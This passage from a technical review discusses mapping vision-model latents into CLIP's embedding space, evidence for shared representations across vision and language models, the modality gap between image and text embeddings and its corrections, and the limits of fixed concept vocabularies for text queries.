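Picking the higher score in each row gives the correct colour for both trucks. But ranking the photographs by their "red" scores puts the blue truck first, because the sunset in its photograph raises the score. A plain patch of colour avoids this problem because it has no background. Colours also vary within a class far more than parts do, so recognising a truck doesn't help much in identifying its colour.

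*Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP does not connect black, white and grey with the concept of colour, perhaps because they are common as backgrounds. Three of the eleven patches are black, white and grey, so this alone could lower CLIP's score by up to 27 points. The mapped encoders used the same text embeddings, so their advantage must come from the image side, possibly because the map, fitted on photographs, doesn't reproduce what CLIP's image encoder does with a blank patch.

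CLIP's colour naming also suffers when an image contains writing. Shown a colour word on a coloured background, CLIP gave the written word 59% of the time, the background colour 38% and the colour of the letters 2%. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) replaced the colour words with nonsense words, and CLIP then named the ink colour in about 78% of cases. But when the experimenters printed "zarp" and added it to the list of possible answers, CLIP gave "zarp" as the colour. Adding the word to the list was enough to make CLIP appear unable to recognise the ink colour, which was still visible in the images.

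A score on one colour test is therefore weak evidence of how well text queries recover colour in general, because it depends on what else the images contain and which phrases compete. An engineer would need frames from a robot's own camera in which a basket's colour varies independently of the carton, the lighting and the background to find out whether the robot's mapped latents encode that colour.

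### Shared representations or imitation of CLIP

Moayeri and colleagues conclude from the success of their maps that diverse models represent images in relatively similar ways. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they grow, whether they learn from images or text.

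A more modest explanation is that the map learns to imitate CLIP. Fitting on ImageNet provides over a million photographs with their CLIP embeddings, and the map may match many of these embeddings by relying on which things tend to appear together in the photographs.

The two explanations overlap, since a matrix can imitate CLIP only if the source already holds the necessary information in linear form. Concepts missing from the data used to fit the map can help distinguish them. The map should fail on these concepts if it only imitates CLIP on familiar images, but should still work if the two spaces have a similar layout. Moayeri and colleagues fitted maps on a third of ImageNet's classes, and these maps worked for the rest, though the target was SimCLR rather than CLIP. The colour patches also favour a similar layout, but that evidence comes from only eleven images. The failure with digits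 is equally consistent with imitation and with an encoder that ignores digits.

In *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models*, Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis (2025) object that a model mapped into CLIP's space must be interpreted using CLIP's notion of similarity. They warn that the mapping could also transfer CLIP's tendency to read printed words to a model that lacks it. That seems unlikely with an affine map, because it can't respond to writing that the source's latents don't encode, and the encoders above could barely read a digit. The broader objection still holds, because CLIP alone determines which phrases lie close together.

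Their alternative replaces CLIP with an ordinary text encoder. They train a small nonlinear network to map a classifier's latents into the text encoder's space, so that the cosines with the 1,000 class names reproduce the classifier's output probabilities. Across about 40 classifiers, accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average. The method removes CLIP's influence, but all its training signal comes from class names, a weakness it shares with the label-trained maps in the previous section. Matching the probabilities also doesn't show that phrases other than class names are correctly aligned with the latents.

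### Language models that have seen only text

A better test of convergence leaves CLIP out and connects a frozen vision model to a frozen language model that has learned only from text. Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2023), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, Ruthardt, Burghouts and colleagues (2024), in *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment*, and Maniparambil, Akshulakov and colleagues (2024), in *From Unimodal to Multimodal*, all did this, with different kinds of map:

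| Study | Map | Test | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Orthogonal matrix | Right word among the nearest 100 of 79,059 | 64.1% |
| Ruthardt and colleagues | Linear | Classes absent from the map's training | 45.0% |
| Ruthardt and colleagues | Nonlinear, four layers | Zero-shot ImageNet | 62.0% |
| Maniparambil and colleagues | Nonlinear, on both encoders | Zero-shot ImageNet | 76.3% |

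Li and colleagues represented each concept by the average latent of its photographs and each word by its average embedding in Wikipedia sentences. They fitted the matrix on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest, leaving out all 1,000 classes the vision models had trained on. Random retrieval would succeed 0.15% of the time, and a map fitted after shuffling the words did no better, so the 64.1% success rate is strong evidence that the two spaces have something in common.

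However, they share only coarse structure. The nearest word was correct for only about one concept in twenty, and Li and colleagues describe a neighbourhood of 100 words as roughly a broad semantic class. The neighbours of the royal palm include "coconut palm", but also "palazzo" and "regal", which relate more to its name than its appearance. When Li and colleagues fitted the matrix on nouns alone and tested it on adjectives and verbs, the nearest word was correct for 3.2% of adjectives and 1.0% of verbs with the best vision model, even with only 1,690 candidates. All the algorithms they tried for aligning the two spaces without matched examples failed.

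Ruthardt and colleagues linearly mapped language-model embeddings of class descriptions into the space of DINOv2, a self-supervised vision model. Accuracy was 45.0% on classes that the map had not seen. As a control, they replaced the embeddings with arbitrary codes, one per class, and accuracy fell to 4.5%, close to chance. The difference must therefore come from relations between classes that the language model had learned from text. This is the clearest evidence here that the two spaces share a layout, since the map was linear, the classes were new to it and the experiment did not use CLIP.

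The direction of the map matters a great deal. In later experiments with captions and two-layer nonlinear networks, mapping text into the vision space gave 52.8% on ImageNet, while mapping images into the language space gave 23.8%. This difference implies that the two spaces hold different content, and Ruthardt and colleagues suggest that language embeddings include information, such as syntax, that no image can predict. Text-to-concept maps avoid this problem because they map into CLIP's image embeddings.

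The highest figure in the table is the weakest evidence, because the choice of training data drew on CLIP's knowledge. Maniparambil and colleagues trained on 20 million image-caption pairs and slightly outperformed a large CLIP model, which scored 75.3%. But they had used CLIP to select 6 million of those pairs, looking for captions that matched about 3,000 concepts, many of them class names from the test datasets. When they trained on only the other 14 million pairs, accuracy was 54.2%.

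Newer encoders do better still, with more training on the text side. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 82.3% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for a large DINOv3 model with a text encoder trained to match it, slightly behind SigLIP 2. According to *dinov3.seg* (2026), this method keeps the vision model frozen but adds transformer blocks and trains the text encoder. The result shows that DINOv3's latents contain enough information to tell the classes apart, but not how much of that information a linear map alone could extract.

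### Tests of the convergence hypothesis

Researchers disagree about how closely vision and language models converge. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) finds that the models share a semantic code that reflects even subtle human judgements. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement is only coarse.

Koepke and colleagues re-examined the measure that Huh's group had used. For each image-caption pair, it takes the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counts how many pairs appear in both lists. DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA shared 13.5% of their neighbours in a collection of 1,024 pairs, but 0.8% in one of 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still shared 35–62% in the larger collections, so size alone does not explain the drop.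 In a small collection, the nearest photograph to a car may be the only other car, whereas in a large one the vision model's nearest image shows a car in the same pose and the language model's nearest caption is about the same make.

Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words. Agreement between vision and language models reached 83–92% of the agreement between two vision models on a measure dominated by the main directions of variation, and 51–58% on a measure that ranks all the distances between images.

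This is a serious objection to the strong form of the hypothesis, but a weaker one to text queries through an affine map. Neighbour lists depend on how much each space stretches each direction. A map fitted by least squares can change the stretching, as it did with the carton and the basket in the four-image example, so a matrix may still map one encoder's space to another's accurately when their neighbour lists differ.

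Similarity scores also need a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with one another and found higher similarity among untrained models (0.864) than among trained ones (0.612), apparently because of shared architecture. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) calibrates its scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models by shuffling the captions 500 times. Shuffling corrects for chance agreement, but not necessarily for similarity due to architecture.

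Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether models agree in how their latents affect their outputs. For each word or class, they computed the direction in which a small push to the latent most increases the model's tendency to output that word or class. They used nearly 600 class names to fit a rotation between the directions of language models and those of ImageNet classifiers trained without text, then tested the rotation on 120 other class names. For example, pushing a classifier's latents along a language model's rotated direction for "elephant" should make the classifier more likely to output "elephant".

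Pushing a classifier's latents along a direction transferred from a language model multiplied the odds of the target class by about 20 on average. On a logarithmic scale, this is 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. The reverse transfer, from classifiers to language models, reached 20%. An unconstrained linear map added only three or four percentage points to either figure. Two thirds of the effect also went to related classes, which is consistent with coarse agreement. DINOv2 and DINOv3 did not align in this way, and Murphy and Brostow think the method needs models trained end to end to produce a semantic output. There is evidence that the latents of self-supervised encoders have a similar layout to those of language models, but not that their directions have similar effects.

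These studies make pure imitation hard to defend as an explanation, because linear maps carry over to new classes even without CLIP. They support convergence mainly for broad categories, where text queries also did best. For finer distinctions, a mapped latent may depend more on what the regression learned from CLIP on ImageNet than on convergence, and success with animals is a poor predictor of success with contact or position.

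An encoder may represent some things that the target embedding space does not. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) looks for features shared by several vision models, but it also found some that were active only in DINOv2 and seemed to concern depth, perspective and the corners of objects. Others were active only in SigLIP and responded both to things and to their printed names. If SigLIP's image embeddings lack the depth features, a map fitted from DINOv2 to those embeddings need not preserve the features, even if DINOv2 represents them clearly.

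## The modality gap between text and image embeddings

An affine map into CLIP's space is trained to reproduce image embeddings, but users query the mapped latents with text embeddings, which occupy a separate region of that space. An image embedding usually has a higher cosine similarity to an unrelated image than to its own caption. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang et al., 2022) described this separation in CLIP and similar models and called it the modality gap.

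Fitting the map more accurately can't remove the modality gap. Least squares sends the source's average latent to the average image embedding, so mapped latents land in the image region of the embedding space, whatever the source is. A perfect map would reproduce the gap exactly. A nonlinear head trained to match image embeddings has the same limitation.

### Measuring the gap

The simplest measure is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, with all embeddings scaled to length one:

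$$\Delta=\|\mu_{img}-\mu_{txt}\|$$

*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025) measures the gap by the angle between the two averages instead. For CLIP ViT-B/32, the angle was 71° on ImageNet and 75° on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The angle changes because each dataset has different averages.

Another measure of the gap is separability, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) fine-tuned CLIP on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, and found a distance of 0.88 and a separability of 99.98%, where chance is 50%.

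Image and text embeddings can still be distributed differently after their averages are aligned. In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) subtracted the average image embedding from the image embeddings and the average text embedding from the text embeddings, so that both sets had the same average. The distributions still differed in 21 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. Image and text embeddings also spread out in different directions and by different amounts, which subtracting the averages doesn't change.

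Most of the distance, though, lies along a single direction. Sharma and Saxena pooled the image and text embeddings of several CLIP and SigLIP models and computed the main direction of variation in each pool. This direction accounted for 94.4–99.9% of the squared distance between the image and text averages, and an embedding's position along it separated images from texts without error. The gap is therefore approximately one vector that all text embeddings share.

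### What a shared offset does to concept scores

Write each concept vector as c = a + g, where g is the shared offset and a is particular to the concept. The score of a mapped latent v, before any division by lengths, is

$$v\cdot c=v\cdot a+v\cdot g$$

Suppose that g = (0, 0, 0.8), that "touching" has a = (0.4, 0.1, 0) and that "above" has a = (0.1, 0.4, 0). Frame A, in which the carton touches the basket, maps to (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). Frame B, in which the carton hangs above the basket, maps to (0.3, 0.5, 0.3). The scores are:

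| | v·g | "touching", without g | "touching", with g | "above", without g | "above", with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame A (touching) | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Frame B (above) | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

Within a row, the offset adds the same amount to every score. Frame A still matches "touching" best and frame B still matches "above" best, so the gap doesn't change which phrase best matches an image. Zero-shot classification works despite the gap because it compares each image with several phrases.

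Within a column, the offset changes scores by varying amounts. Without the offset, frame A correctly scores higher for "touching". With it, frame B scores higher, 0.41 to 0.30, because its third coordinate is larger, perhaps because of something irrelevant like lighting. A planner makes this same comparison when it ranks 500 predicted frames against a single sentence.

Subtracting one text embedding from another removes the offset g, because (a₁ + g) − (a₂ + g) = a₁ − a₂. The score for "touching" minus the score for "above" is 0.09 for frame A and −0.06 for frame B, with or without g. Using "a dog on a sofa" as the second phrase would also cancel g, but the difference would then mostly reflect the presence of cartons and baskets, which both frames contain.

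A cosine is a dot product divided by the lengths of both vectors. The length of v is the same for every phrase, so it doesn't affect comparisons within a row. The text encoder's outputs have length one, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing either. But the remainders left after subtracting g can differ greatly in length. For example, the vague phrase "an object", with a = (0.10, 0.04, 0), has a remainder of length 0.108, while the remainder for "touching" has length 0.412. Frame A's scores without the offset are 0.058 for "an object" and 0.22 for "touching". Dividing by the remainders' lengths changes these to 0.54 and 0.53. Vague phrases lie near the average text embedding, so subtracting the average and then rescaling can inflate their scores.

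### Why the gap forms

Liang and colleagues trace the gap to the state of CLIP before training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and the image and text encoders have different cones. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, confirmed this on 50 random initialisations of CLIP, where the distance between the image and text clusters was much larger than the distances within them. The gap remains after training, even though CLIP's loss is lowest when every image embedding coincides with that of its caption.

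Chowers and colleagues also explain why training leaves the clusters apart. Suppose that all the images in a batch lie at distance δ from caption i, measured along the gap. The caption's own image pulls it closer with a force proportional to δ. The loss also pushes it away from every image that might be confused with its own, and these pushes add up to δ(1 + S)/2, where S is the total probability that the images in the batch assign to caption i. The net pull is

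$$\frac{\delta\,(1-S)}{2}$$

Early in training, a caption slightly nearer the images than the others receives more than its share of probability. A caption with S = 1.2 moves away from the images by 0.1δ, and a more distant one with S = 0.8 moves closer by the same amount, so the captions end up at the same distance from the images. Later, nearly all of each image's probability goes to its own caption, every S approaches 1, and the force along the gap vanishes. After that, training aligns images and captions only in the other directions.

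The result is a constant offset between image and text embeddings, roughly perpendicular to the differences among images and among texts. It adds about the same amount to every image-text cosine, and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change CLIP's loss. Chowers and colleagues proved that this offset arises when gradient descent moves the embeddings directly, starting from two tight clusters. Real encoders share weights across inputs, so the proof applies to them only loosely.

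However, a gap can form without separate cones at the start. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) removed the causes others had proposed, including the initial cones, and still found a gap after training. They suggest calling it a "contrastive gap". Mager and colleagues did something similar with two small transformers that had identical starting weights. They trained the pair to match two distorted views of the same handwritten digit, so the experiment involved neither text nor an initial separation.

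The outcome depended on the temperature, which is 1/t in the notation of CLIP's loss. At 0.01, the value CLIP reaches in training, the distance between the two encoders' outputs was 0.75 at the end, and a linear classifier could always distinguish them. At 0.09 the distance was 0.07, and above that temperature the classifier did no better than chance.

Mager and colleagues explain this by the pairs that the encoders cannot match correctly. At a low temperature τ, the loss for such a pair is roughly

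$$\frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

where $a_{ii}$ is the cosine of the real pair and the maximum runs over all candidates. If a wrong caption beats the right one by 0.05, the loss at τ = 0.01 is about 5. Squeezing all the cosines together until the difference is 0.01 cuts the loss to a little over 1, although the wrong caption still wins. When an image's cosines with all captions are nearly equal and well below 1, the captions form a tight cluster at some distance from the image, which is the gap.

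This account also helps explain the role of mismatched pairs, such as photographs with irrelevant captions, which no encoder can match reliably. According to Mager and colleagues' summary of the earlier experiments, Liang and colleagues found that pushing the two clusters together raised the loss when the data contained mismatched pairs and the temperature was low. Raising the temperature or removing the mismatched pairs eliminated this increase. According to *ViCLIP-OT* (2026), Yaras and colleagues also attribute the gap to mismatched pairs and the learned temperature.

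Simon Schrodi and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the gap arises because captions contain less information than images. "A dog" fits thousands of photographs, and one text embedding cannot coincide with thousands of different image embeddings. Chowers and colleagues respond that when a dataset has only two images and they share one caption, the loss is lowest when all three embeddings coincide. This example is far smaller than CLIP's 400 million pairs, so it shows only that vague captions do not always produce a gap. In the digit experiment, a gap formed even though both views contained the same kind of information. Vague captions may still enlarge the gap, since they also create pairs that the encoders cannot match with confidence.

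Yi and colleagues instead attribute the gap to "dimension collapse", in which images and texts occupy different hyperplanes (flat slices with one dimension fewer than the whole space). They prove that the loss is lowest with no gap, even if each kind of embedding has to stay within a cone. If images and texts occupy different hyperplanes, however, the gap shrinks only to the smallest angle that the hyperplanes allow. Chowers and colleagues produced counterexamples in both directions. Clusters that varied equally in every dimension developed a gap, and clusters that had collapsed onto a line ended up perfectly aligned.

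Both sets of theorems can be right, because Yi and colleagues describe the lowest possible loss and Chowers and colleagues describe where gradient descent stops. But training may not reach the lowest loss, so the theorem about the minimum can't show what causes the gap in practice. The explanation with the best experimental support is low temperature combined with two separate encoders, which produced a gap in the digit experiment when most of the other proposed causes were absent.

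Raising the temperature can narrow the modality gap but make zero-shot classification worse. When Mager and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP at a temperature of 0.70, the distance between image and text embeddings fell from 0.88 to 0.02, but zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 51.9% to 15.5%. Yet when linear probes were trained on labels to detect objects in the same image embeddings, their average precision rose from 18% to 70%. The performance of trained probes and text queries may therefore change in opposite directions.

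### Mean-centring and constant shifts

Someone who maps latents into a frozen CLIP model can't change its training, but can correct the vectors afterwards. Mean-centring subtracts the average image embedding from the mapped latent and the average text embedding from the concept vector, then rescales both to length one:

$$v'=\frac{v-\mu_{img}}{\|v-\mu_{img}\|},\qquad c'=\frac{c-\mu_{txt}}{\|c-\mu_{txt}\|}$$

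Canizales and colleagues used it with their affine maps from image classifiers into CLIP, following SpLiCE, a method that describes CLIP embeddings with a few words. They computed the text average from the 13,000 most frequent words in COCO captions and the image averages from the datasets they studied.

Multiplying out the numerators shows what centring does to a score:

$$(v-\mu_{img})\cdot(c-\mu_{txt})=v\cdot c-\mu_{img}\cdot c-v\cdot\mu_{txt}+\mu_{img}\cdot\mu_{txt}$$

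The term $\mu_{img}\cdot c$ is the concept's average score over all the images, and $v\cdot\mu_{txt}$ is the image's average score over all the texts. The last term is the same for every pair. Apart from rescaling, centring therefore subtracts the average of each column and each row from the table of scores. With the two frames and two phrases above, the correct pairs score 0.04 and the wrong ones −0.04.

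A centred score therefore measures how much more strongly an image matches a concept than is usual for that concept and that image. If every frame from the robot's camera shows a basket, the centred score for "basket" will be near zero in all of them. The score also depends on which images are averaged. Subtracting ImageNet's average from robot frames would leave in whatever distinguishes the robot's frames from ordinary photographs, and that shared difference would affect the scores of some phrases more than others.

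Centring fits neatly with an affine map. If $\mu_{img}$ is the average over the images used for fitting, the map's constant drops out:

$$Wz+b-\mu_{img}=W(z-\bar z)$$

The centred score then depends only on how the latent differs from the average latent. Centring also offsets a side effect of least squares, whose outputs vary less than the embeddings they are fitted to. With an R² of 0.67, the mapped latents have about two thirds of the variance of CLIP's embeddings, so their average has more effect on an uncentred cosine. A contrastive head may place its outputs away from CLIP's image embeddings, in which case it is safer to subtract the average of the head's own outputs.

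A constant shift moves one cloud of embeddings onto the other, for instance by adding $\mu_{img}-\mu_{txt}$ to every text embedding. This closes the distance between the averages, but it is a poorer remedy than it looks. The shifted score is

$$v\cdot(c-\mu_{txt}+\mu_{img})=v\cdot(c-\mu_{txt})+v\cdot\mu_{img}$$

and the last term still varies from image to image. The shift has swapped one offset for another, so a comparison of many frames by one phrase can still go wrong.

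Comparisons of phrases for one image survive the shift if the score is a plain product. With distances or cosines, the shift can change the ranking, because it lengthens some text vectors more than others. Chowers and colleagues avoid this by first removing from the shift any component along the directions in which the texts vary:

$$g'=g-VV^{\top}g$$

where the columns of V are the main directions of variation among the texts. Shifting by g′ alters every text's distance from a given image by an equal amount (in squared terms), and the nearest text stays the nearest. If the gap is far from perpendicular to the texts, little of it is left in g′. They then ignore the directions in which the texts vary least, and accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for closing more of the gap.

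### Noise, learned aligners and baseline descriptions

Some systems train a network on text embeddings and later feed it image embeddings, for example to write captions without having seen any images in training. Adding random noise to the text embeddings during training makes the network tolerate slightly displaced inputs. Noise alone handles the gap poorly because it is spread across all dimensions. In a space of 512 dimensions, noise with a total length of about 0.8 has a standard deviation of only 0.035 along any one direction, so an image embedding displaced by 0.8 along the gap would be about 23 standard deviations away. It makes sense to subtract each modality's average embedding first and use noise to cover the differences between individual images and captions. Yuhui Zhang and colleagues combined the two steps in 2024.

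A learned aligner replaces the constant shift with a network trained to predict a matching image embedding from a text embedding. Text-to-image generators often contain one, as does GenRL, a method for training agents from text prompts. An aligner can correct different phrases by different amounts. But many images fit one phrase, and a network trained with squared error will predict something like the average of their embeddings. The predicted embedding for "touching" would then also reflect things that often appear alongside contact in the training images, such as hands or tabletops, and a mapped latent could score well by representing those objects.

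Using a baseline description requires no training. In *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents using the cosine similarity between CLIP's image and text embeddings as the reward. They embedded each camera image with CLIP's own image encoder, so their results involve no map from another representation. For a humanoid robot, the goal might be "a humanoid robot kneeling" and the baseline "a humanoid robot". They drew a line through the two text embeddings and moved the image embedding part of the way towards its nearest point on that line before comparing it with the goal embedding.

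With $c_0$ for the baseline and $c_1$ for the goal, let p be the image's position along the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the goal, and let d be its distance from the line. Their reward then works out as

$$R=1-\tfrac12\left[(1-p)^2\|c_1-c_0\|^2+(1-\alpha)^2d^2\right]$$

At α = 0 this is the ordinary cosine with the goal. At α = 1 only p matters, and since p depends on the image through $v\cdot(c_1-c_0)$, the shared offset cancels. The gap is roughly perpendicular to differences between texts, so it contributes mainly to d, and raising α reduces its influence. Rocamonde and colleagues present the method as a way to discard irrelevant features of the scene, but it also suppresses the gap.

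At α = 1 the reward also excludes any image feature on which the two sentences don't differ. Most intermediate values of α worked better than either extreme. On the kneeling task, the baseline brought CLIP's rewards closer to human labels for every size of CLIP model, with the largest gains for small ones. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the baseline produced a smoothly rising reward, but only after the scene was given realistic textures. The paper's best-known result, a humanoid that learned five of eight poses, used no baseline. The baseline is therefore helpful but not essential, and the experiments can't separate the effect of removing the gap from the effect of removing the other features.

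### When closing the gap helps

Reports on the value of closing the gap conflict. Liang and colleagues improved zero-shot accuracy and fairness by changing its size, but in a similar experiment by Chowers and colleagues, ImageNet accuracy benefited from a slightly wider gap and image-to-text retrieval on COCO was best with the gap left alone. Sharma and Saxena trace such conflicts to two things that researchers often leave unspecified, namely which operation they applied and how they then used the scores. They tested four operations on CLIP's and SigLIP's own embeddings in three uses:

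| Operation | Classification (points of accuracy) | Retrieval across modalities (mean recall) | Retrieval from a mixed pool (ranking quality) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a fixed offset along the gap direction | −2.06 | −0.069 | +0.132 |
| Delete each vector's component along it | −2.13 | −0.071 | +0.135 |
| Delete the component, then rescale to length one | −9.14 | −0.143 | +0.122 |
| Mean-centre | +2.47 | −0.014 | +0.169 |

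Recall and ranking quality range from 0 to 1. Cross-modal retrieval ranks captions for an image or images for a caption. Mixed-pool retrieval ranks images and texts together in one list.

Classification gets worse because subtracting a fixed vector m from the image embedding changes each class's score by a different amount, $-m\cdot c$. In Sharma and Saxena's test, accuracy fell by only two points, but 27% of the predictions changed. About 8% of images went from right to wrong, 6% went from wrong to right, and the rest of the changed predictions went from one wrong answer to another.

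Mean-centring also subtracts a different amount from each class's score, but it raised accuracy. This is probably because it removes the class's whole average score rather than only the part along the gap. A class name that scores well with every image is predicted too often, and centring corrects this. Centring should work best when the classes are about equally common, as they are in most benchmarks.

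Rescaling does the most damage in retrieval. Deleting the gap component and rescaling to unit length cut mean recall from 0.851 to 0.707, and a formula that partly undoes the rescaling of the candidates brought it back to 0.844. As with "an object" in the example, the length of the remaining vector seems to be informative, and dividing by it discards that information.

The retrieval results also suggest that errors like the one in the two-frame example, where the offset put the wrong frame first, are not common in CLIP. Deleting the offset made retrieval worse, but it would have improved retrieval if such errors were common. CLIP is trained partly to pick the right image for each caption, so training has presumably kept v·g from doing much harm and may even have made it useful. An affine map fitted by least squares is not trained this way, so its errors along the gap direction could disturb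 the ranking of images more than v·g does in CLIP, although nobody seems to have measured this.

The mixed pool is the only case where the gap is clearly harmful. An image query returns other images first, whatever they show, and ranking quality in Sharma and Saxena's main test was 0.0002. Deleting the gap component raised it to 0.216, and mean-centring raised it to 0.242. The same problem would arise when scoring predicted frames against both a sentence and a photograph of the goal, because the photograph would nearly always get the higher cosine similarity.

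Sharma and Saxena then used their account to predict the effects on a CLIP-type model with a different architecture. They got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, but only one of seven measured values fell within the predicted range, so their theory predicts whether an operation will help more reliably than how much it will help.

Yi and colleagues found that narrowing the gap lowered CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-10, which was 89.0% at the start. A constant shift reduced the angle from 75° to 7° and accuracy to 81.0%. Projecting images and texts onto the dimensions that both occupy reduced the angle to 5° and accuracy to 86.4%. Removing the few dimensions that contribute most to the gap reduced the angle only to 72°, but accuracy fell to 15%. The size of the remaining gap did not predict accuracy. Mager and colleagues found the same when they changed training by adding mismatched pairs from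 within one modality to the contrastive comparisons. With 1% of such pairs, the distance fell from 0.88 to 0.12 and ImageNet accuracy rose from 51.9% to 54.0%. With 50%, the distance fell further, to 0.05, but accuracy dropped to 46.3%.

Chowers and colleagues instead argue that closing the gap makes answers more stable. Switching a query's template from "a photo of a" to "photograph of the" changed the classification of one dog photograph from "dog" to "frog". Such changes can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. They model these disturbances as random noise in the text embeddings. Closing the gap leaves the margin between two phrases unchanged but reduces the effect of the noise, which is proportional to the image's distance from the average text. Suppose an image lies 0.8 away along the gap and 0.3 away in the directions where texts vary. Its total distance is √(0.64 + 0.09), or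 about 0.85. Closing the gap reduces this to 0.3, so the noise has about a third of its former effect.

In their experiments, closing the gap with g′ made answers more stable under random noise in every model they tested and didn't change accuracy without noise. It also helped when they stored the embeddings at low numerical precision. The theorem doesn't cover real rewording, because rewording moves text embeddings mostly within the directions where texts vary and hardly at all along the gap. Accuracy on reworded answers to questions about images still rose.

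The gain depends on comparing vectors by distance, as Chowers and colleagues do. With plain dot products, shifting every text embedding by the same vector adds the same amount to all of an image's scores, so noise changes the ranking as often as before.

All these tests used the text-image models' own image embeddings. Canizales and colleagues centred latents from an affine map but report no comparison with uncentred ones. An engineer can start with raw cosines to rank several phrases for one mapped latent, because the shared offset cannot change their order. Using raw cosines to rank many latents by one phrase is riskier. A few dozen labelled frames would be enough to compare the raw score with a centred score and with the difference between two phrases' scores.

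## Concept vocabularies chosen in advance

The corrections for the modality gap change how a latent scores against a phrase, but someone still has to choose the phrases. Every latent has a best match in any list of phrases, or vocabulary, even if none of the phrases fits. If the list is "door", "wall" and "key", a photograph of a giraffe might get cosines of 0.18, 0.17 and 0.15. A softmax with t = 100, about the value CLIP learns, then gives "door" a probability of 0.71.

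The softmax compares phrases only with one another, so it cannot reject them all. A separate threshold for each phrase makes this possible. For image search with affine maps, Moayeri and colleagues accept an image for a phrase only if its score is at least a set number of standard deviations above that phrase's average, so an image of a giraffe can fall below all three thresholds. Thresholds do not help when a phrase fits an image well but leaves out the relevant detail.

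### Locked and unlocked doors

Suppose an agent's latents separate locked doors from unlocked ones, and the map preserves the difference. The list again contains only "door", "wall" and "key". With invented vectors of length one, the cosines are:

| | "door" (1, 0, 0) | "wall" (0.6, 0.8, 0) | "key" (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked door (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Unlocked door (0.8, 0, −0.6) | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0 |

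The two latents have a cosine of only 0.28, but their scores are identical because their difference, (0, 0, 1.2), is perpendicular to all three concept vectors. In general, scores for K phrases can capture differences in at most K directions, so three phrases miss at least 509 of CLIP's 512 dimensions. Several thousand varied phrases may cover every direction, but a difference can then appear as tiny changes in the scores for hundreds of phrases, none of which describes it.

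Including a loosely related phrase in the vocabulary can be worse than having no related phrase at all. If "key" were at (0, 0.8, 0.6), perhaps because captions mention keys and locks together, the locked door would score 0.36 for "key" and the unlocked one −0.36. Someone reading these scores would reasonably conclude that the agent had seen a key.

### Four ways a vocabulary can fail

The simplest fault in a vocabulary is a missing concept, like "locked" here. Adding it takes one run of the text encoder, but someone first has to suspect that it matters.

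Entries can also overlap. "Door", "doorway" and "entrance" probably have similar embeddings, so small errors decide which ranks first, and a switch from one to another need not reflect any change in the agent. Phrases for things that often occur together overlap too. *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) projected CLIP's own embeddings linearly onto a list of concepts. When CLIP labelled a picture "sea", the top concepts included a hammock and a paddleboard, neither of which was visible.

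A third fault is that the text encoder may embed a phrase badly. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, put "not" in front of every entry in a large vocabulary. The average cosine between an entry and its negation was 0.87, or 0.61 after mean-centring, which is higher than the typical cosine between a photograph and its own caption. Pairs of opposites averaged 0.72, or 0.14 after centring, so "unlocked" is probably a better query than "not locked". Moayeri and colleagues avoid negated phrases by requiring a low score for the positive phrase. An empty corridor would also score low for "locked", so the search should also require a high score for "door".

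Some distinctions have no short name. A robot's latents might separate grips that will hold from grips that will slip in half a second, and no common word or two-word phrase describes the second kind. Moayeri and colleagues noticed that CLIP's text encoder weights the words of a long query unevenly, so a long description is a poor substitute.

Example images help to tell these faults apart. If a linear classifier trained on labelled frames can separate locked from unlocked doors in the mapped latents, the map has preserved the information and the problem is with the phrases. If adding the phrase "locked" fixes it, the vocabulary was only missing that concept. If no wording works, either the text encoder handles the phrase badly or language has no compact expression for the distinction.

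### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model scores an image for a list of named concepts and then predicts its class from those scores alone, usually with a linear layer. Each concept's contribution to a class is its score times a weight, so a person can see which concepts decided the prediction. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced these models in 2020. Training them required images labelled for every concept, but those labels aren't needed when the concepts are scored with text queries in a pretrained text-image embedding space.

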